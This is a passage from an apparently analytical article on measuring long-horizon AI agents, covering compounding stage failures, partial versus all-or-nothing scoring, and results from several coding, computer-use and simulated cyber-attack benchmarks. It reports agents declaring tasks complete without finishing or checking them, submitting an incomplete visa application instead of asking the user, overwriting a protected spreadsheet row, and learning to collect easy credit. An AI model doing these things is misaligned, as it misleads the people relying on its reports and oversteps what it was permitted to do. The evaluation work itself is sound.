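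The way the comparison is set up can also produce a residual. If the tester allows 30 minutes for each of the four stages but only an hour for the whole migration, the separate attempts have twice as much time in total. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting one comparison with equal budgets per stage and another with equal total budgets. A snapshot also reveals part of the plan, as visible checkpoints do, so if the agent is given only the goal in the full run, part of the residual measures the difficulty of working out the plan.

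Earlier work can also affect results when the residual is near zero, because its harms and benefits may cancel out. An agent may fail some runs because it damaged its own code and pass others because it already knows the project. Deng and colleagues found signs of such a benefit in SWE-Milestone. Midway through a project, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when they attempted the same milestones from fresh snapshots, because they didn't have to explore the code again. Late in the project they needed more turns, as faults accumulated.

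### Snapshots that do not fit the agent's own work

A tester normally makes snapshots from one reference solution, but an agent may solve the early stages in another valid way. Suppose the reference solution puts given and family names in two columns of the customer table, while the agent would have created a separate table of names. When the agent starts from the snapshot, it writes an interface for the reference design instead of its own, which might be harder to write an interface for. The pass rate for the early stages then comes from one design and the pass rate for the interface from another, so their product does not predict how often the agent would complete the whole migration with either design.

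Peng and colleagues offer three ways to handle this. The tester can state that the results apply only to the reference path, build later snapshots that fit each earlier solution, or simulate how agents move between states. The second is the most practical for the shop. Whenever a full run by the agent passes the storage check, the tester saves a copy and later starts new attempts from it. These attempts measure what happens after work that passed the check, including any faults the check missed. They can't measure what happens after perfect work, so the reference snapshots remain useful for comparison.

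If a task branches or lets an agent retry, the tester needs the simulation instead of the simple product. There may also be several equally reasonable ways to divide up the task. Under the paper's method, testers calculate the residual for each division and claim a result only if its sign is always the same. Two acceptable divisions could give opposite signs, which the paper lists among the findings that would weaken its case.

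The paper proposes a procedure and reports no measured residual. As of July 2026, Peng and colleagues knew of no study that had carried out the whole procedure. Several benchmarks do carry out its most informative part, which is to compare agents continuing from correct earlier work with agents continuing from their own earlier work.

### SWE-Milestone: new features against broken old ones

In SWE-Milestone's separate tests, an agent starts each milestone from the developers' code. In the continuous tests, a new milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on. Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness had the best continuous score, 38.03%, compared with more than about 80% in the separate tests. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

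These are not completion rates, so they can't go into the formula for the residual. Deng and colleagues combine two measures. *Recall* is the share of a milestone's new tests that the agent makes pass. *Precision* compares the number of tests it fixed with the number of old tests it broke:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either of them is low.

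This score drops sharply when an agent breaks existing features. A milestone has on average 17 new tests and more than 6,200 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 62 old ones (1%) has a recall of 100%, a precision of 22.5% and a score of only 37%. One fault in a widely used function could break that many tests. The best continuous score, 38%, is therefore not the share of the work that agents did. In that configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55% of the new tests with a precision of 37%.

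As the projects went on, the running total for recall kept rising almost in a straight line, especially for the strongest models, so agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate. But the total for precision soon flattened out, because agents broke old features and left them broken. A tester who looked only at new tests would conclude that the agents coped well with long projects.

For Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Deng and colleagues tracked every test that began to fail until it passed again or the run ended. Failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the total. A reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attributed about 57% of all recorded events to faulty logic rather than missing parts or unnecessary changes. That classification depends on one model's judgement, but the growing share of inherited failures was measured directly from test results.

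The best configuration, which used Gemini 3 Pro, fully completed only 13.37% of the milestones. Most of the milestones that agents completed came early or depended on little earlier work. This is what we would expect if agents' own mistakes hurt their later work. Later milestones could also have been harder for other reasons, but the high scores in the separate tests make that less likely. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

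### ChainSWE: the same bugs on correct and inherited code

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, make a closer comparison. They assembled 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, 304 bugs in all. All but three chains contain exactly three bugs. Seven models attempted every bug in three ways:

- With correct code, the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs are already in place.
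- With inherited code, the agent works on what it left behind after the earlier bugs, but starts a new conversation.
- With inherited code and memory, it also keeps the conversation.

To make sure the bugs were solvable, the team kept only chains in which Qwen3.7-Max fixed more than half the bugs when it started from correct code.

On average, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier code. For GPT-5.5, the gap grew along the chain. Starting from correct code, it fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs, so the later bugs were evidently no harder. Starting from its own code, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%. The two figures for first bugs are close, as expected, because the agent has not inherited anything at that point.

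The loss looks much smaller if only whole chains count. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains with correct code and in 17.0% with inherited code. Using the first figure as the prediction gives a horizon residual of only 0.16 nats. Most of the extra failures must therefore have fallen in chains where the agent would have missed at least one bug anyway. An agent that fails to fix the first bug may also fail to fix the next two, but the chain has already failed by then. When an agent inherits its own code, a company that counts fixed bugs would therefore lose a lot, but one that needs every bug fixed would lose little.

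The paper's own tables cast doubt on the size of the loss. In two appendix breakdowns, which also average over all models and configurations, success falls by only 2 to 10 percentage points when bugs are grouped by source dataset, and by 4 to 8 when they are grouped by age. An average over groups can't fall by 22 points if no group falls by more than 10. The tables still show that inherited code lowers success, but the true loss per bug could be a third of the headline figure.

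To find out which failures an agent's earlier work caused, Jin and colleagues looked at second and third bugs that the agent had failed to fix when it started from its own code. In the simplest configuration they counted 663 such failures. In 318 of them, which they call *chain errors*, the same agent had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. The success rates by position imply about 900 failures, so the count of 663 may leave some out.

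Some chain errors may be due to chance. An agent that can fix a bug half the time will often succeed in one attempt and fail in another, whatever code it starts from. Counting the opposite cases, in which the agent succeeded on its own code and failed on correct code, would show roughly how many chain errors chance alone could produce. Repeated attempts at each bug would give a better estimate.

When the team could trace a chain error to a single file, the agent had changed too little while fixing an earlier bug about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one project, GPT-5.5 edited only two of the four files in the developers' fix, and a test for the next bug failed even though the agent had changed the right file for that bug. In another, it changed a file it should have left alone, and four previously passing tests failed after the next fix.

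Some omissions are not the agent's fault. A developer's fix sometimes reorganises code in ways that the bug report doesn't mention, and a later test may depend on the reorganisation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some agents failed because of requirements like these, which nobody could have inferred. In such cases the correct code contains information the agent could not have had, so the comparison overstates the harm done by the agent's own work.

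Keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average. Agents fixed 36.9% of bugs with it and 36.5% without it, although keeping it raised GPT-5.5's rate from 42.2% to 46.8%. This suggests that the trouble lay in the code and that remembering the conversation couldn't fix it. But these conversations were short. Without any summarising, the longest context in a chain averaged about 64,000 tokens when the conversation was kept and 48,000 when it wasn't. The result is therefore weak evidence about runs that process millions of tokens.

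### SWE-Marathon and context compaction

When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called *compaction*. This could plausibly cause failures. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), programmers who work with agents commonly find that compaction removes crucial information, which the agent then has to find again, and sometimes also the user's earlier instructions. In SWE-Milestone, agents read and searched the code much more just after a compaction.

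In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 20 software projects, such as writing a C compiler in Rust or building a working copy of the chat service Slack. They estimate that each project would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every project, for a total of 1,300 runs, with time limits of two to ten hours. The average run processed 27.2 million tokens, and no combination completed more than 30% of its runs.

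In Terminus 2, a harness used with seven models, none of the 71 scored runs with compaction succeeded, while 8.9% of the runs without it did. If runs with compaction also had an 8.9% chance of success, and were independent, all 71 would fail only about once in 750 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Compaction is only one of several possible causes. A harness compacts the conversation when it gets long, and a conversation often gets long because the agent is stuck. On a task to rewrite robotics software, failed runs used about four times as many tokens as successful ones. The agents in the 71 runs may have been failing before the harness wrote any summary. The two groups may also have contained different tasks and models. Terminus 2 gave some models a context of a million tokens and others only about 200,000, so it probably had to summarise sooner for the models with smaller contexts.

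Other warning signs in the data have the same weakness. Claude Code's success rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest series of identical tool calls grew. Repetition may waste the time an agent needs to finish, but an agent that is already stuck will also repeat itself. Desai and colleagues found evidence of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures they attributed to agents. A tester can't conclude that better checking would have prevented these failures without knowing how often successful agents checked their work just as poorly.

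*ChainSWE* comes closer to an experiment, because each model attempted the same bugs with and without summaries. The harness summarised older messages once the conversation passed 50,000 tokens. Averaged over the seven models, the success rate with correct code was 61% without summaries and 62% with them. With inherited code, the rates were 41% and 38%. The share of completely fixed chains rose from 17.0% without summaries to 18.7% with them. These small, inconsistent differences give no reason to think that summarising usually ruins a run, but many of the runs were probably too short to trigger it.

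### Experiments that separate the causes

A snapshot lets a tester change one possible cause of failure and hold the others fixed. To test whether compaction causes failures, the tester could save a run, including the code and the full conversation, just before the harness writes its first summary. Several attempts would continue from that point with the summary and several with the full conversation, all under the same remaining budget. If both groups fail equally often, compaction accompanies failures without causing them. If the group with the full conversation does better, the summary hurt performance. The model needs enough room in its context window to continue without a summary, so the tester may have to trigger compaction early.

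The same approach can separate the effects of the conversation and the code. The tester stops the shop's migration after the storage stage and restarts the agent on the programming interface in four ways, with its own or the reference storage code and with its earlier conversation kept or cleared. *ChainSWE* covers three of the four combinations:

| | Conversation cleared | Conversation kept |
|---|---|---|
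| **Agent's own code** | 36.5% | 36.9% |
| **Correct code** | 58.9% | Not tested |

Repairing the code helped far more than clearing the conversation, which made little difference. The missing combination, repaired code with the original conversation, would show whether a record of failed attempts does harm even when the code is sound, as the wrong answers in Sinha and colleagues' rewritten records did. This is awkward to test because the conversation would describe code that no longer exists, so the tester would have to tell the agent about the replacement or edit the conversation to match.

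Clearing a conversation also removes useful information, such as the reason for an earlier decision. If the success rate doesn't change, the benefit of a cleaner context may have offset the harm from losing this information. A third group that starts with a short, accurate note about the earlier work would help distinguish the two effects.

To test whether more verification helps, the tester can run the project's existing tests after every stage and show the agent the results. This is aimed at the failure seen in SWE-Milestone, where agents added features but didn't notice what they had broken. The comparison group needs the same extra time and tokens but no test results, since extra time alone might improve an agent's work. The existing evidence is only a correlation. Deng and colleagues found that agents that ran tests moderately often scored best, and agents that kept editing the same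 files without testing them scored worst.

Extra verification might raise the completion rate only by making the agent better at each stage, without reducing the harm from earlier mistakes. To check, the tester should repeat the stage tests with the extra verification and calculate a new residual. Suppose verification raises the pass rate for each of the four repairs from 80% to 90%, and the completion rate from 10% to 16%. The predicted completion rate rises from 41% to 66%, and the residual is still 1.41 nats. The agent has become better at single repairs, but full runs fall as far short of the prediction as before. If the completion rate had risen to 40%, the residual would have dropped to 0.5 nats, so verification would have removed most of it.

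Such experiments can stop at the next checkpoint instead of running to the end of the task. If a change raises the success rate of full runs from 10% to 20%, a tester would need about 200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it raises the rate of passing the next checkpoint from 60% to 80%, about 80 short attempts in each group are enough. The snapshots for these attempts should come from many tasks and several runs of each, because 80 restarts from a single snapshot would show only what happens after one particular piece of earlier work.

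## Should partial progress count, or only the finished result?

In an experiment that stops at the next checkpoint, reaching that checkpoint counts as success. Testers disagree about whether a benchmark's main score should also give credit for reaching checkpoints or only for finishing tasks. The better rule depends on what an unfinished task is worth and what people will use the score for.

### The case for counting only finished tasks

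Suppose an agent gets three of the four stages of the online shop's migration right but breaks the client. With equal weights, its partial score is 0.75. An agent that never opens the database scores zero, but customers can still sign up because the old shop still works. The partial score ranks a broken shop above a working one. The same problem arises with payments. If an agent charges a customer's card but fails to record the order, it has done half the work, but the customer is worse off than if it had done nothing.

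A checklist could give an agent points for the parts of a task it got right, even if it made a serious mistake elsewhere. One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* involves an application for a DS-2019, a form that exchange visitors need for a US visa. Some financial evidence is missing, and the agent should ask the user for it, but weaker agents submitted the incomplete application. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the workbook instead of adding the approved purchases.

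Outcome scoring can also use fewer checks, which means fewer chances for wrong verdicts and loopholes. This advantage disappears if the tester counts a task as finished only when the agent passes every checkpoint, as *OSWORLD 2.0* does.

Scoring only the finished result gives credit for any route to it, whereas checkpoints can favour one route. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) takes its checkpoints for ten computer-security puzzles from published solutions. This works because each puzzle has a single solution path, but most long tasks have several.

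A partial score may not measure progress towards the goal. One task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* is a game of chess against Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any person. The score depends on how long the agent lasts before checkmate, so an agent that loses more slowly scores higher, although it may be no closer to winning.

### The case for partial scores

Unfinished work is often useful. If an agent completes 99 of 100 independent renames, a person can quickly do the last one. A programmer could also finish a migration that already has a correct schema and storage code, provided someone notices where the agent stopped. Partial work is generally worth more when the parts don't depend on one another.

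A tester can learn from a failed run even when the user gains nothing from it. Qin and colleagues describe three failed runs on a sales-analysis task with nine requirements. According to the logs, the first agent met three requirements, the second met five and the third met all nine, but the official verifier rejected the third agent's saved file. A developer would look for a different fault in each run.

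Qin and colleagues also compared runs with and without access to written procedures. In 879 pairs, access made no difference to whether the agent passed. With access, the partial score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of those pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. This near-even split could mean that the procedures helped on some tasks and hurt on others, or that they had no effect and scores varied from run to run. To tell which, a tester would need to measure how much scores differ between repeated runs under the same conditions.

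With partial scores, a tester can detect differences between agents in far fewer runs than with completion rates. If one agent completes 1% of its tasks and another completes 2%, a tester would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If their average partial scores are 0.40 and 0.50, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 140 runs of each are enough.

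### Many partial successes, few passes

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 17 models each attempted 46 tasks once. Most of the 782 runs ended between no real progress and a pass:

| Partial score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |
| 0.05 to just under 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| 0.95 or more (a pass) | 50 | 6.4% |

Outcome scoring would treat the first two groups alike. If only perfect scores counted, the average pass rate would be 3.2%, and ten of the 17 models would tie at zero.

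Partial scores separate some of these tied models more convincingly than others. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 passed any tasks, but their average partial scores were 0.25 and 0.10. Four other models passed one task each, with averages from 0.27 to 0.32. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, the margin of error over 46 tasks is about 0.09. Kimi K2.6's lead over Grok 4.20 would then be larger than chance would usually produce, while the four models with one pass would remain practically tied.

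The benchmark also recorded 90 near-misses with scores from 0.75 to just under 0.95, almost twice as many as passes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* interprets these as runs that failed only at the last few steps or checks, and gives Kimi K2.6 as an example. Kimi's four best near-misses scored between 0.89 and 0.94 and account for nearly a third of its total credit. But all four came from the eight tasks that the benchmark labels easy because the average model earned at least half the credit. One of these tasks rewards the agent for testing as much of a program's code as it can, and another for reducing the cost of a computing schedule. On such tasks, a near-miss may be a finished solution that falls slightly short of the target.

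Ranking the models by number of passes gives a noticeably different order from ranking them by average partial score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74 (1 means identical rankings). The many ties in the number of passes explain little of the difference, because ties alone would lower the correlation only to 0.98.

Chance probably explains more, because 14 of the 17 models passed between zero and three tasks. A model with a true pass rate of 4% would pass at most one of 46 tasks 45% of the time, and three or more 28% of the time. The ranking of these 14 models by passes is therefore largely luck. This is a good reason to compare models on this benchmark by partial score, but a partial score is not a substitute for finishing the task.

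Partial scores also distinguish between agents that stop too soon, whose failed runs all get zero under outcome scoring. In failed runs that the agent chose to end, Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51 and Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11. On a task to speed up database queries, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at 0.92. It would probably benefit from checking its work more carefully, whereas Kimi K2.6 first needs to keep working.

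### Half the credit, a fifth of the tasks

The best agent in *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. Since completed tasks earn full credit, it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed. The same calculation for the other leading configurations gives these results:

| Configuration | Completion rate | Average partial score | Average on failed tasks |
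|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several calls per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several calls per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one call per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 ranks second by partial score and fifth by completion rate. The benchmark's designers conclude that Claude Opus is better at turning partial progress into finished tasks. This may be true, but the results are weak evidence for it. Four configurations have partial scores within 0.6 percentage points of one another, so their order on that measure means little. GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 with one call per step completed 20, but each attempted every task only once, so this difference could also be due to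 chance.

The best Claude Opus 4.8 configuration produced about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5. In relative terms, its partial score was 11% higher and its completion rate was 58% higher. These results are at odds with the designers' conclusion that extra computation raises partial scores but not completion rates. However, because these are different models, the comparison can't show what extra computation would do for either one.

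GPT-6 Astra's later result of 72.6% on the benchmark is a partial score, so it can be compared with the 54.8% but not with the 20.6%. Astra's completion rate can't be calculated from this score alone. Astra completed about 52% of the tasks if it earned 43% of the credit on the ones it failed, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, but only about 32% if it earned 60% of the credit on them.

The published breakdown by task length covers four models but not Claude Opus 4.8. It groups tasks by how long they take a skilled person:

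| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row rule out only completion rates above 16% for each model, because that group has just 17 tasks. Combining the two longest groups gives a clearer result. GPT-5.5 completed one of those 38 tasks and 14 of the 70 shorter ones. That difference would be unlikely if length didn't matter. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, so they could still help compare agents there.

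Many of the failures again involved stopping too early. *OSWORLD 2.0* used GPT-5.5 to label each run's behaviour, and people checked the labels. In 90 of GPT-5.5's own 108 runs, the model stopped or declared the task complete without finishing or properly checking important work. Running out of steps or time was a serious problem in only one run, which helps explain why higher step limits did not raise the model's completion rate.

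### Progress before the first success

Partial scores can show improvement even when no model finishes the task. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. None finished, but with the same budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

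The first complete run came in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. With a budget of 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the runs it finished. The average would also have been 22 if all ten runs had stopped at step 22 and none had finished.

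The rising average was a useful warning, but it was not enough to predict when a model would first succeed. In the earlier tests on a second simulation, which has seven steps, even the most recent models averaged at most 1.4 steps and never completed more than three. By May 2026, AISI had reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished this simulation in three of ten attempts. A low partial score is therefore poor evidence that complete success is far off.

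Agents are at an earlier stage of progress on the ten security puzzles of Al-Kaswan and colleagues. In preliminary tests, no agent fully solved any of the puzzles. The best of the ten models in the benchmark still passed an average of 35% of the checkpoints, and the partial scores allowed comparisons that completion rates could not.

### Does all-or-nothing scoring create the collapse?

An all-or-nothing score can make a gradual change look sudden. On some tasks, small language models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many of these jumps to the way researchers scored the answers.

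The argument starts from the observation that a model's prediction error usually falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, the paper assumes that the loss per token, a measure of this error, is (N/c)^α for a model with N parameters, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly with N. If an answer has L tokens and the score counts it only when all of them are right, the expected score is about p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 and then to 0.95 raises the all-or-nothing score from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 and then to 0.25.

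Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Performance jumped when only exact answers counted, but improved gradually when the score counted the edits needed to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump by giving an image classifier credit only if it recognised several handwritten digits correctly in a row.

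With stages in place of tokens, this is the compounding formula for agents. Suppose successive agents become more reliable at each stage of a 50-stage task:

| Chance of passing a stage | Completion rate | Stages passed if failures don't affect later stages | Stages passed if the first failure blocks the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 90% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 95% | 35% |
| 0.97 | 22% | 97% | 51% |
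| 0.99 | 61% | 99% | 78% |

The first agent has a 90% chance of failing 20 runs in a row, so a tester would probably conclude that it collapses before 50 stages. The last agent completes most of its runs, although nothing changed abruptly between the two.

An agent's score may therefore collapse at a certain task length because its reliability at each stage is too low for that many stages, so the collapse doesn't prove that the agent loses an ability at that length. But the scoring rule can't explain the whole collapse in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test, because the error rate per move rose with the size of the puzzle.

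The formula also assumes that the parts of an answer succeed or fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. For agents, the assumption can be very wrong. If every checkpoint in *OSWORLD 2.0* had an independent 54.8% chance of passing, a task with 27 checkpoints would succeed about once in 11 million runs. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks. Some tasks are much easier than others, and checkpoints within a run tend to pass or fail together, so the formula can't reliably convert an average partial score into a completion rate.

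Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with continuous measures doesn't remove every sudden jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tried this on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, using two continuous measures based on the probabilities the models gave to the answers. Performance still began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported jumps are artefacts, and they don't rule out real ones.

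Another reply is that people often need the whole answer. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes this argument from Jason Wei, who helped write the BIG-Bench paper and said that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. The shop likewise needs a working client. If an agent's chance of passing each stage rises from 0.95 to 0.99, its completion rate on a 50-stage task rises from 8% to 61%, so a small improvement at each stage makes it much more useful for the whole job.

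The jumps can be hard to predict even if scoring explains them. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will jump or when. Wei similarly says in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the jumps are not easy to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

The choice of weights can decide which of two agents looks better. Suppose that in the shop's migration, a run that fails one stage also fails all the later ones. Agent A usually gets the early stages right but rarely finishes the client. Agent B more often fails at the start, but it usually finishes if it gets past the schema:

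| Stage | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | 95% | 70% |
| Storage code | 90% | 60% |
| Programming interface | 50% | 55% |
| Client | 15% | 45% |

The same runs give very different scores under different rules:

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal weights | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Client has double weight | 53% | 55% |
| Schema check split into three equal checks | 73% | 62% |
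| Half the score reserved for finishing | 39% | 51% |
| Outcome scoring | 15% | 45% |

Doubling the weight of the client puts Agent B ahead. Splitting the schema check into three checks, each with the same pass rate as the original, widens Agent A's lead, although neither agent has done more work. A tester could accidentally produce this effect by writing more checks for the parts that are easiest to check.

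If one agent has a higher pass rate than another at every checkpoint, it ranks higher under any positive weights. The ranking may depend on the weights when each agent is better at some checkpoints, so testers should publish the pass rate for each checkpoint to let readers try other weights.

Giving every step equal weight is also a choice that affects the score. Before any model completed the 32-step simulation, the best single run in AISI's tests reached step 22. That is 69% of the steps, but only about six of the 14 hours (43%) that a human expert was expected to need for the whole attack, because the last ten steps were evidently slower for a person. Weights based on human time depend on uncertain estimates, though, and AISI later put the whole attack at 20 hours.

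### Matching the score to the purpose

Someone who has to decide whether to use an agent needs a different number from someone who is trying to improve it:

| Purpose | Main score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Completion rate on realistic tasks | How often failures do damage; for dangerous abilities, also the stages reached |
| Forecasting | Pass rate per stage and average partial score across successive models | Completion rates at several task lengths |
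| Diagnosis | Pass rate at each checkpoint among the runs that reach it | How each run ended |
| Training | Credit for checkpoints, with a large reward for finishing | Completion rate on hidden tasks |

A release decision should take into account the cost of failed runs as well as the completion rate. Suppose a finished migration is worth $2,000 to the shop and repairing a broken one costs $1,000. An agent that completes 30% of its runs and breaks the shop in the rest loses an average of $100 per run. An agent with the same completion rate that leaves the old shop working whenever it fails gains an average of $600 per run.

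A developer testing for dangerous abilities should also consider partial progress, because a person might be able to supply the missing steps. But a completed test can overstate the danger. AISI warns that its simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't prove that a model could attack a well-defended network.

Schaeffer and colleagues say continuous scores are probably better for forecasting, because all-or-nothing scores may need a lot of data to measure low success rates accurately. A forecaster should still measure completion at several task lengths, since agents in the seven-step simulation went from low partial scores to complete runs within months.

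Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, but outcome scoring often gives every attempt the same score. If an agent completes 1% of its runs, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Checkpoint scores can rank these failed attempts, but the developer still needs hidden tasks to detect an agent that has learned to collect easy credit.

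Testers who publish results for several purposes should report both the completion rate and the partial score. They should choose the main score before seeing the results, since the best agent in *OSWORLD 2.0* can look half successful or one-fifth successful depending on the score used. They can also report the average partial score for failed runs alone, because completed tasks raise both the completion rate and the overall partial score. In the example above, Agent A completes 15% of its runs and earns 56% of the credit in the rest, while Agent B completes 45% and earns only 23% in the rest. Agent A's developer should work on the programming interface and the client, where most of its failures begin. Agent B's developer should start with the schema, where more than half of its failures begin.
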